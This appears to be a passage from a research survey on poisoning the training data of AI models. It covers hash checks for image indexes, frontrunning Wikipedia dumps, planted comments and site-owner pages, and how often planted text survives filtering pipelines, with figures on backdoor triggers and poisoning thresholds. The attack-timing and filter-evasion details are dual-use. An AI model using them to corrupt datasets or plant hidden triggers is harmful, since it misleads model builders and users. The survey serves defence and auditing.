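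Practice is still uneven across other datasets. allenai's *pixmo-points*, an index of pictures in which people have marked objects, includes SHA-256 hashes and a few lines of code for checking them. Exact matches are especially valuable for this dataset because its labels are pixel coordinates, and even harmless cropping would put them in the wrong place. RefinedGAW's download tool compares hashes during the download and reports whether it has recovered the archived text. By contrast, *Theia* (2026) took 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a dataset published as labels and URLs without the images. *Theia*'s software rejects incomplete files and error pages saved as pictures, but those checks would not detect a complete picture substituted by a domain's new owner.

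### The reviewers' objection

These habits are relevant to the IEEE reviewers' objection that the attack works only when standard integrity checks are missing. The reviewers expected a paper about an attack to either defeat an existing defence or reveal a weakness that researchers had overlooked, and they thought this one did neither.

Carlini and colleagues reply that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks. That is a slight exaggeration if FaceScrub counts as large, since its maintainers published hashes for its 100,000 images. But most scripts for downloading FaceScrub ignored those hashes, which supports the researchers' broader point that a known defence is useless if people don't apply it. The default settings in img2dataset also support that point.

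The reviewers' comparison with SQL injection is less convincing. Programmers can prevent SQL injection without losing anything of value, whereas checking hashes would have removed most of the CC3M images that were still online. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this in the same reply, explaining that LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". The reviewers called the protection standard without weighing this loss, which is probably the main reason clients leave the check off.

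### A perfect match with a bad file

A matching hash proves only that two files are the same, so its value depends on which copy the maintainer hashed and when. For CC3M, the files from 2018 are about as good a baseline as an index can have.

LAION-400M has a worse problem because nobody kept the original image files, so the hashes must come from a later download. By April 2022, five months after the release, 43% of the images had changed. Most of those changes were presumably harmless. But if the maintainers hashed the changed images, every client that checks the hashes will accept them, including any that an attacker planted.

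LAION assembled LAION-5B in summer 2022 and hashed its images in March 2023, at least six months later. LAION does not make clear whether it hashed copies saved in 2022 or downloaded the images again. If it downloaded them again, anyone who had taken over an expired domain in the meantime could have had a poisoned image recorded as genuine. LAION writes that comparing hashes admits only images it has already checked. But it checked them against lists of known illegal material, and its researchers do not inspect individual images, so the check would not have revealed poison.

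If a site uses cloaking to give the maintainer's crawler an altered picture, the maintainer will hash the altered version. Clients who receive that version will keep it because it matches the hash, and if the site later serves the genuine picture to everyone, clients will discard it. A maintainer can reduce this risk by fetching each picture both as a crawler and as a browser, and publishing a hash only if the two copies match.

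### Public logs of hashes

Clients also have to trust the index. A dishonest maintainer, or an intruder on the maintainer's server, could send one client a version with altered captions and hashes while sending everyone else the normal one. The client's downloads would match the altered hashes and pass the ordinary check.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log modelled on certificate transparency. Certificate authorities issue certificates that confirm the identity of websites. Certificate transparency records these certificates in public logs that allow additions but no deletions, so a site's owner can discover a certificate that an authority issued to an impostor. A dataset log would record the address, caption and image hash $(url_i, c_i, h_i)$ of every entry, and clients could check that they had all received the same index.

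The log can hold one hash for the whole dataset instead of billions of separate entries. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which proposes the method for audio data, hashes each sample's identifier, label and file hashes together. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash, called the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing a single label changes the root, so the maintainer can publish the root alone, and the training program can exit before training if the data do not match it. Proving that one sample belongs to a dataset of $N$ samples takes about $\log_2 N$ hashes, which is 33 for an index the size of Re-LAION-5B.

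Some distribution systems provide part of this protection automatically. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of photographs of dog droppings, is available through systems that derive a dataset's address from a hash of its contents. Changing the files changes the address, so a reader can confirm that a download is the version a paper used. *Atlas* (2025) goes further by logging signed records of how companies transform datasets and train models on them, along with known good values for comparison.

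A log exposes some dishonest parties and has no effect on others.

| Dishonest party | What a public log does |
|---|---|
| A maintainer who sends different clients different indexes | Exposes the version that does not match |
| An intruder who edits an index after publication | Exposes the edit |
| A maintainer who gives everyone the same poisoned index | Preserves evidence, but raises no alarm |
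| A site that replaces a picture after collection | Nothing, though the image hash exposes the change |
| A site that gave the maintainer an altered picture | Nothing |
| A download tool that skips the hash check | Nothing, unless its developers also log the program's code |

The log's operator could show different roots to different clients, which would recreate the split view in the log. Clients can detect this only by comparing the roots they received. A maintainer can make the comparison easier by publishing the root in several places that different people control, such as a paper and a public code repository.

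## Timing and delaying snapshots of pages anyone can edit

Hashes and public logs can confirm that every client has the same copy of a Wikipedia dump, but they don't protect against frontrunning, where the dump itself contains a false edit that editors soon removed from the live page.

Training corpora have relied heavily on these dumps. According to Carlini and colleagues, English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a much larger corpus. The multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

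### Why a known schedule matters

Carlini and colleagues found that editors of the English Wikipedia undid about half of bad edits within five minutes and took 2.5 hours on average. In 2022 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, copied the English edition into a dump twice a month. With two windows of 2.5 hours in a 720-hour month, a false edit made at a random moment would have about a 0.7% chance of getting into a dump.

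Frontrunning raises that chance because the timetable is public. The dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Wikimedia published their progress live. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in a fixed order and at a nearly steady rate. A run took almost a day, so the programs reached different articles at different times, but the schedule changed little from one dump to the next. An outsider could predict roughly when the programs would reach a particular article.

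Most of the predictions Carlini and colleagues tested were right to within about 30 minutes. The dumps don't list the real copying times, so the researchers compared their predictions with estimates, which could be off by as much as 27 minutes on average. Together the two errors come to about an hour. Editors took longer than that to undo 32% of bad edits, so even a rough prediction would often have been good enough.

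### The estimate for English Wikipedia

To find out how much of Wikipedia was exposed, Carlini and colleagues combined these errors with a record of every edit from January 2021 to June 2022. They identified reversions by stock phrases in the editors' comments, and measured the time between each reversion and the edit just before it.

They counted cautiously. Suppose the software copied an article at some unknown moment between 14:00 and 14:50. A false edit at 14:10 might have been in time, but the researchers would not count it. They would count one from before 14:00 only in proportion to its chance of surviving until 14:50, although the software may have copied the article much earlier. For $N$ articles with one false edit each, the share that reaches the dump is then at least

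$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i s_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if the edit to article $i$ came before the earliest possible copying time and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is the probability that it survived until the latest possible one. With the most favourable timing, $F$ was 6.5%.

The 6.5% figure is more useful as the success rate of each attempted edit, which is about nine times the rate for randomly timed edits. Poisoning 6.5% of all articles would have required editing every one, and nobody could make millions of false edits in a day without being noticed. The figure depends on several assumptions, some of which raise it while others lower it.

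| Assumption | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia does not limit the attacker's edits or ban the attacker | Too high |
| The attacker chooses the best timing, which the researchers knew only with hindsight | Slightly too high |
| The attacker tries each article only once | Too low |
| Each reversion undid the edit just before it | Too low, as some of the vandalism was older |
| Editors undo poison as fast as ordinary vandalism | Unclear, as poison may be subtler but a burst of edits attracts attention |

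Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia because they thought a live test would be unethical. They calculated the 6.5% from other people's edits, and nobody has shown that a real attack would do as well. They told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and its staff acknowledged it.

### Smaller editions

The same calculation for 35 other language editions gave results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of them were more exposed than the English edition.

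Smaller editions are often easier to frontrun because the software copies them faster, so predictions of when it will reach an article tend to be off by less. They also change less between dumps, which keeps the pace of copying steadier. Some larger editions, such as the Spanish and Italian, had rates close to the English edition's.

An edition with a low estimate may still be vulnerable. Where people edit rarely, the copying times are hard to estimate, and the cautious method then leaves out most of the edits that might have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues say this is why the figures for Slovak and Slovenian are very low. They also had no usable dumps for German, Chinese or Czech. Even with low estimates, small editions are a concern for anyone building a multilingual corpus, because Wikipedia tends to make up a larger share of the text in multilingual datasets than in English ones.

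### Copying articles in random order

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. In the first, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order over a full day. An attacker would still know the day but not the hour, and a false edit would have to stay up for all 24 hours to be certain of getting into the dump. An edit that lasts $d$ hours has a chance of $d/24$. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to remove a bad edit, the protected share is

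$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.90.$$

The protection varies greatly with how closely people watch an article.

| Time before an editor removes the change | Chance that the dump contains it |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.3% |
| 2.5 hours | 10% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours or more | 100% |

Random order removes about two thirds of the risk, based on a rough comparison of the 10% that remains with the 32% of bad edits that outlast a prediction error of an hour. The 6.5% estimated without any defence is a less fair comparison because it is a deliberately low estimate, while the 10% is an average chance.

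The 2.5-hour average may also be too low. By the researchers' own figures, editors take more than a day to undo about a tenth of bad edits, and those edits alone would account for at least 2.4 hours of the average. The true protection is therefore probably somewhat below 90%.

Shuffling the articles does little to protect an edition that the software copies in an hour, because slow corrections would typically come after the copying had finished. Wikimedia would also have to spread the copying over a day. An attacker with several accounts could put a false statement back each time an editor removed it, and the 90% figure holds only if nobody does this.

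### Holding the copy back for a day

In the second defence, Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime before releasing the dump. It would have to ignore everyone else's corrections, since an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements.

If the initial copy contained 1,000 bad edits, waiting five minutes would reduce that to 500, and waiting a day would reduce it to 100. Users of a monthly dump would hardly notice the delay, so delaying the snapshot seems a better trade-off than hash checks, which cause image datasets to lose many files.

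The 50% and 90% figures count only bad edits that somebody eventually undid. If the copy also contained 200 that nobody ever noticed, a day's wait would catch 900 out of 1,200, or 75%. Waiting longer would help on quiet articles and in languages with few editors, where a false statement may stand for weeks. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence would stop changes that look valid to a reviewer but affect a model.

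A dataset builder can apply much the same delay without Wikimedia's help, because Wikimedia also publishes the full history of its pages. Suppose an article about a bridge gave the opening year as 1932 until someone changed it to 1952, and an editor restored the correct year 40 minutes later. If the April dump contained the wrong year, a builder with the May history file could see that this version lasted only 40 minutes and use the previous one. The builder could do this for every article, using only versions that lasted at least a day, but would have to process terabytes of old versions.

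Comparing three consecutive monthly dumps takes less work. A sentence that appears in April's dump but not in March's or May's was probably short-lived, and the builder can leave it out. This also discards some good-faith sentences that editors later improved, and the builder has to wait a month for the later dump.

### Wikimedia's exports in 2026

Wikimedia has since changed its dumps, though apparently not because of poisoning. On 12 January 2026 it decided to publish a new set of exports and stop making mid-month dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its engineers' public task tracker. The engineers describe the new files as more stable and do not mention poisoning. They did not announce the change in advance, so some users learned of it when the dump due on 20 January did not start.

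The new system works from stored tables of page versions instead of reading the live wiki article by article. The table of current versions is updated daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. The exports still start on the 1st of the month because the engineers kept the old timetable. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* reports that in a full run, exporting the history of English Wikipedia took about 26 hours, while 855 smaller wikis took between 36 seconds and about two hours each.

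The predictions from 2022 don't apply to these files. An edit is now included if the table has picked it up before the export, no matter when the software writes that article to the file, so exporting the articles in random order would make no difference. Whether the new system is easier or harder to frontrun depends on how regularly the tables take in new edits, which nobody has published a measurement of. A waiting period would work well with the new system because Wikimedia now stores the page histories that show how long each edit lasted.

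Wikimedia also still runs part of the old system. Wikimedia Phabricator lists the complete XML dumps as deprecated, meaning that users should switch to the new ones, but the engineers have no plan to remove the pages-articles file. This file contains the current articles without most of the discussion pages, so it is a natural choice for a text corpus. The findings from 2022 may still apply to it, so an auditor needs to know whether a corpus used this file or the new dumps. Ending the mid-month dumps halves the number of opportunities for an attack, but each dump also remains the latest one for longer.

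In April 2026, Wikimedia's commercial data service, Wikimedia Enterprise, added a revert-risk score to the data it supplies from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of structured facts. Dataset builders who use the service could hold back high-risk entries until the next release. But a careful attacker's changes might well get a low score if they look like ordinary good edits.

### Common Crawl has no editors

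Common Crawl's archives also appear every month, but the dates are less regular. The April 2026 crawl ran from 10 to 23 April (Common Crawl, *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), and the June crawl ran from 2 to 18 June (Common Crawl, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

In reply to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel described how the crawler chooses pages. The software keeps a large list of known addresses and scores each one, mainly by how prominent its site is and how long ago the crawler last visited. It limits the number of pages from each site and divides the chosen addresses among 100 batches, which the crawler fetches one after another. The software follows fixed rules when it chooses from the list, but which addresses get onto the list depends partly on chance, and small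 sites end up in more or less random batches.

This gives wikis and forums in the archive some of the benefit of random order. If the crawler could arrive at any moment in a two-week period, a bad edit that lasted 2.5 hours would have about a 0.7% chance of being copied, the same as a randomly timed edit to Wikipedia in 2022. Common Crawl adopted the method before the research on frontrunning. Nagel, replying to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, wrote that the approach was still the same apart from minor adjustments. As of November 2026, Common Crawl had announced no change made to prevent poisoning.

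Unpredictable snapshot times don't stop a site's owner, who can leave false text in place until the crawler comes. A delay doesn't help either, because no trusted editor will correct the page while the dataset's builder waits. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl also has no trusted earlier version to compare a page with, and that there is no realistic limit on how much an honest update can change. An online shop, for example, may replace its whole catalogue overnight. People other than the owner can also add text to a site's pages, as Graf and colleagues showed with planted comments.

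Earlier crawls can only partly replace a trusted version. Paris and colleagues count 0.7 billion addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before among the 2.14 billion pages in the August archive, so about a third of the pages had no earlier copy. For others the last copy may be old, since Common Crawl (2026) explained in July that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. An auditor therefore tends to have the oldest copies of the pages where a sudden change would be most suspicious. Even a recent copy may be false, since it shows only what the site published at the time.

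Common Crawl's size offers limited protection against planted text, because dataset builders select parts of it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that a megabyte of planted text would make up 2.5 billionths of the archive. If the same megabyte passed the filters for CC-100, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl, it could make up 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. As with Wikipedia, speakers of less common languages are the most exposed.

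### Agreement between independent sites

Without editors or a trusted version, a builder can still compare content across sites. Carlini and colleagues suggest, for example, that a client accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. Carlini and colleagues did not build or test such a check, because its design depends on how the builder processes the data.

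The check works only if the sites are independent, and counting domains is a poor way to establish that. Suppose twelve sites date the opening of the bridge to 1952 and three to 1932. A vote favours 1952. But if nine of the twelve copied the date from Wikipedia and two others belong to one company, each date has only three independent sources. Copying is a particular problem after frontrunning, since a false date from one bad dump could spread to many sites that reuse Wikipedia's text and then appear to have wide support. Common ownership is also a problem, since domain records seldom reveal it. Carlini and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of reaching agreement on a blockchain among parties who don't trust each other.

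Text is harder to check than captioned images. Two honest writers rarely state a fact in the same words, so a program would have to extract the claims before comparing them, and it would make mistakes. The builder would also have to count supporting sites before deduplication, which removes many of the repeats that show agreement.

The hardest choice is how strictly to check claims against other sites. If the builder keeps only claims that several independent sites support, the corpus loses local news, original research and much of what people write in smaller languages, because a lot of true information appears in only one place. If the builder removes only claims that other sites contradict, an attacker can evade the check by writing about something no other site mentions, such as an invented product or a meaningless trigger phrase. A builder could reserve the strict rule for subjects where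 errors are dangerous and other sources are plentiful, such as drug doses, and for other subjects have a reviewer check pages that contradict other sites.

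## Estimating how much planted text survives filtering

Few dataset builders compare a page's claims with those on other sites, so once a crawler has stored a planted page, usually only the ordinary curation pipeline can still keep it out of the training data.

### What a pipeline removes

A filtering pipeline discards nearly everything the crawler collects. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the models trained on Dolma 3, reports how many web documents remain after each step, starting from 104 Common Crawl archives.

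| Step | Documents left (billions) | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 | 100% |
| Rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 | 15.4% |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| Removing near copies | 9.8 | 3.9% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |
| Choosing the final mix by topic and quality | 3.15 | 1.2% |

Much of the loss comes from removing duplicates, since Common Crawl fetches many pages repeatedly. In a newer corpus, removing exact copies alone cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

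These losses are weak evidence of safety. A pipeline that discarded 99% of its documents at random would also discard about 99% of the poisoned ones, but their share of the corpus would stay about the same. A filter reduces that share only if it removes planted text at a higher rate than other text.

Deduplication can even help planted text survive. From each group of near-identical documents, Dolma 3's developers keep the most recently crawled copy. If someone changed a sentence on a page between two crawls, the pipeline could keep the altered copy and drop the original. A builder could reduce this risk by comparing the copies in a group before choosing one.

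### Filters that judge form

Rules about length, symbols and repetition can't detect whether a sentence is true. Quality classifiers mostly measure how closely a document resembles a small reference set of good documents. The builder chooses this set and trains the classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text. For Dolma 3, the reference set consisted of explanations and chatbot conversations.

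Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a document $x$:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of finding $x$ in the reference set, and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is the probability of finding it in ordinary web text. A document that is four times as likely in the reference set scores 0.8. A document's accuracy affects its score only if false documents look different from true ones. The filter is still useful, because models trained on the selected text generally did better on a test of science questions. But Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the "quality" it measures is closely related to similarity to the reference set in style or subject.

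In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a language model to change the presentation of 100,000 web documents while keeping the information, then scored both versions with three widely used classifiers. Between 5% and 7% of the documents were rejected in their original form but accepted after the rewrite. The language model may have introduced some errors, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all three classifiers gave the rewritten versions higher average scores.

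Part of the problem is how developers train these classifiers. A large language model first rates sample pages for educational value, and a small classifier learns to copy its ratings. When human annotators rated 100 documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower on a five-point scale. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages.

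### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE for estimating the chance that planted text reaches a finished corpus. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{placed}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{placed}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{captured}).$$

Planted text reaches the training data only if someone gets it onto the page, it survives extraction from the HTML, and the resulting document passes the filters. An auditor can measure each stage separately to see which one stops the most planted text.

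Graf and colleagues first applied the method to public comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4%. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they edited the stored copies, replacing existing comments with short questions and answers that promoted a claim. The extraction tool kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases.

They then ran the documents through Dolma 3's filters. The general rules kept 28.8% of them, the English filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying these gives 5.5%. Deduplication made no difference, because each planted comment sat on a different page. The whole estimate is therefore

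$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13% of Common Crawl pages. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, and it assumes that the attacker tries every one of them. In an archive the size of August's, 3.4% of the pages would be about 73 million.

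The estimate is more useful as a success rate per attempt. To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post on only about 6,300, a scale at which comment spammers already work.

The first factor is probably too high. It counts pages that display comments, and many of those don't let a stranger add one. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% had a form that worked without an account. If an attacker used only those forms, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Moderators and spam filters, which the simulation didn't include, would lower it further.

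The method can also show that a route lets through almost no planted text. Graf and colleagues examined over a million slots for automated advertisements in stored Common Crawl pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement arrives only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded document whose text the crawler could not read as part of the page. A few contained ordinary text, none of it written by an advertiser.

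This result doesn't cover advertisements that a publisher writes into the page itself, which Graf and colleagues deliberately left out. *Time* sends AI crawlers sponsored passages of this kind, so a builder can't assume the crawler will miss them.

### When the attacker owns the site

A hostile site owner doesn't need a comment form, so the probability of placement is 1. But the comment study sampled pages that Common Crawl had already stored, and nothing guarantees that the crawler will fetch a new page. If $N$ is the number of planted pages, $c$ the share that the crawler fetches, $k$ the share whose planted text survives extraction and $s$ the share that passes the filters, the expected number of documents in the corpus is

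$$E = N \times c \times k \times s.$$

As an illustration, suppose that the crawler fetches all of an owner's 1,000 pages and that the rates from the comment study apply. Then

$$E = 1{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 40.$$

If the crawler fetches only 300 of the pages, the expected number falls to 12.

These rates may not apply to split-view poisoning, however. A planted comment is a small part of a page that somebody else wrote, and the filters score the whole page. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, not far from the 5.5% of pages with planted ones, so the 5.5% mostly reflects the quality of the text around the comments. A hostile owner writes everything on the page, so the pass rate could be much higher or much lower.

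The language filter removed about 60% of the documents that reached it, largely because Common Crawl has pages in many languages. A site written entirely in English would avoid nearly all of that loss, raising the expected number from 40 to about 98. Extraction tools are also designed to keep a page's main text, so 71.9% may be too low for an owner who plants text there.

Other differences favour the builder. An owner who produces 1,000 similar pages may lose most of them to deduplication, and a blocklist can remove the whole site at once. Pages on one site tend to pass or fail together because they share a template. The figure of 40 is therefore an average over many hypothetical sites, and a real site might contribute no pages or several hundred.

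Graf and colleagues also asked a language model to revise planted comments repeatedly, using feedback from the filters. The revisions did not significantly improve survival. This result is reassuring about comments but less so about whole sites, because the model could not change the rest of the page.

### Tracing the output of deployed tools

*Anti-AI in the Wild* studies tools that people run against crawlers. It examines whether Common Crawl had stored any output from tarpits or from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies faulty code and text.

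Searching the archive for distinctive phrases does not work for Poison Fountain, because the service writes new material for every request. Each error that the researchers confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 samples, and the strings that did recur were ordinary ones, such as licence notices and the names of real software. A program that looked for invented names in code did not work either, because it wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names.

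The researchers therefore searched by address. They collected 173 candidate addresses from Reddit posts and comments and kept eight that community members had disclosed as serving generated content. They looked up each address in Common Crawl's index, downloaded every stored page and checked whether it contained a tool's output. Three of the eight addresses had pages with such output in the archives from January to June 2026.

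| Source | Stored captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes tarpit | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

If the six archives were each about the size of August's, the 564 documents amount to one page in 23 million. The true count is higher, because the search could not find sites that pass on Poison Fountain's output without announcing it. The total also leaves out 4,353 distinct documents that Common Crawl had stored from two hosts run by the developer of iocaine, another tarpit. Those hosts were not counted because no Reddit post had disclosed them.

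All three sources in the table belong to people who built the tools, so the table may not reflect ordinary users' sites. The only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight had no record in Common Crawl. Another site blocked AI crawlers, and one built its text in the browser, so its stored page was empty.

The researchers searched FineWeb, which covers crawls up to June 2025, to see whether any of this material had reached a published corpus. Only Nepenthes had pages in that period. Two of the crawls contained 36 Nepenthes pages, and one of these appeared among the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second, so it almost certainly came from there.

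The search found one page, about as many as the researchers expected. When they ran stored Nepenthes pages through their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% survived, so they could expect about one survivor from the crawl's 34 pages. But finding one page is weak evidence for that rate. At 3.0%, the search would have found nothing about a third of the time, and a true rate of 1% could easily have produced the same result.

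### How the pipelines treated faulty text and code

The researchers also ran fresh output from the tools through their reconstructions of four public pipelines. For code, they used the pipeline behind the StarCoder2 programming models, which kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of raw source files from GitHub.

StarCoder2's filters barely changed the share of defective code in a sample that human annotators had checked. It was 66.5% before filtering and 65.2% after. The filters check properties such as line length, duplication and whether a program generated the file, so code with reversed logic can pass them all.

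StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, while Poison Fountain serves code to web crawlers. Somebody would first have to upload Poison Fountain's code to a public repository, so the 93.6% does not mean that most of it ends up in training data.

Results for text varied much more between pipelines.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
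| Nepenthes pages stored by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Of 1,000 crawled pages, between 1 and 508 would remain in the corpus as documents at the two tools' rates. This range is a better guide for an auditor than the single figure of 40. The rates for unfiltered pages are low partly because only 28% of those pages were in English.

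DCLM's high removal rate for Poison Fountain is weak evidence that the pipeline can detect planted text, because it removed nearly all of the genuine documentation too. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, and 97% of its removals came from a single formatting rule that removed real documentation at an even higher rate. Builders have good reasons to change such rules, since models need technical text. Beam's developers, for example, sort pages by subject before filtering them, and tested whether this saves technical material that the standard filters would discard. A pipeline changed to keep more real documentation may also keep more of the imitation.

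Learned classifiers were no better at filtering out planted text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier scored Poison Fountain's text higher on average than ordinary FineWeb documents. DCLM's classifier, used alone, accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of unfiltered English pages.

How much tarpit text survived filtering depended heavily on a trivial formatting detail. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a pipeline will reject babble just because a person would recognise it at once.

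The weakness isn't limited to these tools. The researchers took three attacks that had successfully poisoned models in earlier studies and compared each poisoned document with its clean original. Survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned version survived filtering more often.

Six language models were given the annotators' instructions and asked to find the errors, but they did not reproduce the human judgements. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the best model reached 0.57, while the human annotators reached 0.92 with one another. The models most often missed errors that required reading the whole document. All six were small or open-weight models, so stronger ones may do better, but running a strong model over billions of pages would be expensive.

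### Entry, quantity and harm

The single FineWeb page proves that a tarpit's output can pass from a live site into a released corpus. The amounts found so far are tiny, and the researchers trained no models on the material, so they have not shown that it harms models.

Openly published propaganda is far more common in training data. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for state media, including independent public broadcasters. These outlets supplied 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, somewhat more than the 0.13% in the comment estimate. The share reached 7.8% in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. In CulturaX, another multilingual corpus, text coordinated by the Chinese state matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia, according to *How much Chinese state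 coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*

The closest evidence of an effect on released models also comes from state media. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* found that models were more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This comparison shows only a correlation, but the study also includes training experiments on an open model. People can read the same state media pages as crawlers, so this is evidence about biased text in general, not about split views.

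Commercial developers may filter their data better than the public pipelines do, but outsiders can't check. The vocabulary of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, offers a clue. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) found Chinese terms from gambling and pornography sites among the model's tokens, the units into which it divides text, and inferred that such spam was common in OpenAI's data. The inference is reasonable, but developers can build a vocabulary from a different sample than the one they train on, so spam may have made up a different share of the training data.

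### Rewriting the data with a model

Some dataset builders use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They planted four kinds of material in documents that had already passed the filters, split the documents into paragraphs, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

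| Planted material | What had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word | The repetition | 1.0% |
| An unsafe answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps meaning and discards odd wording, so it destroyed most of the triggers and nearly all of the gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims. The unsafe answers survived in 70% of documents, even though their triggers usually did not. Paraphrasing is therefore useful against crude backdoors but a poor defence against false statements. A builder could also ask the model to check facts, but Graf and colleagues did not test that.

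Rewriting adds a fourth factor to the HALFLIFE formula. For planted claims, this factor would reduce the 40 documents in the earlier illustration to about 26.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that changing a document's presentation can raise its quality score, so a builder who rewrites pages before filtering them could help a bad page pass. Scoring the original text first avoids this. The builder should also keep the original, because an auditor can't match a paraphrase to the stored page by comparing hashes.

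### Measuring one's own pipeline

Because survival varies so much, a builder should repeat the HALFLIFE measurement instead of relying on a survival rate someone else measured. The builder can add harmless marked sentences to private copies of pages from their own crawl, placing some in comments and some in the main text, then run the copies through the pipeline and count the marked documents that remain after each stage. Counting the two placements separately shows how much an outsider could plant through comments and how much a site's owner could plant in the main text.

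If none of 1,000 independent test documents survives filtering, the true survival rate is probably below 0.3%. At 0.3%, an attacker with a million crawled pages would still place 3,000 documents in the training data. Test pages from a single site give a weaker limit because they tend to pass or fail together.

If comments are the weak point, the builder can remove them before extracting the text, or filter them separately from the article, as Graf and colleagues suggest. Removing them all would also remove much useful discussion, such as corrections that readers leave under a mistaken article. Separate filtering keeps more of that discussion, but a fluent false comment may pass that filter too.

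## How few poisoned documents can change a model

An auditor who knows how many planted documents could reach a corpus still has to judge whether that many would change a model trained on it. Researchers have tested this by poisoning training data and measuring how the resulting models behave. A few hundred documents were enough to produce one simple behaviour, while a more complex one took roughly half a million.

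### A thousand images among 408 million

Carlini and colleagues ran the experiment closest to split-view poisoning, using the LAION-400M dataset. In a private copy of the dataset, they replaced images from expired domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, and left the captions unchanged. They then trained OpenCLIP, an open version of the CLIP model that matches pictures with text.

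With 1,000 replaced images, the attack made the model put a particular picture in the wrong category 60% of the time. In a second test, the aim was to have the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a particular picture as unsafe. Another 1,000 replacements achieved this more than 90% of the time. As a share of the dataset, 1,000 images come to

$$\frac{1{,}000}{408{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000025 = 0.00025\%.$$

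The paper's main text gives the same figure, but its appendix misstates the percentage by a factor of ten, so anyone quoting the result should check the division.

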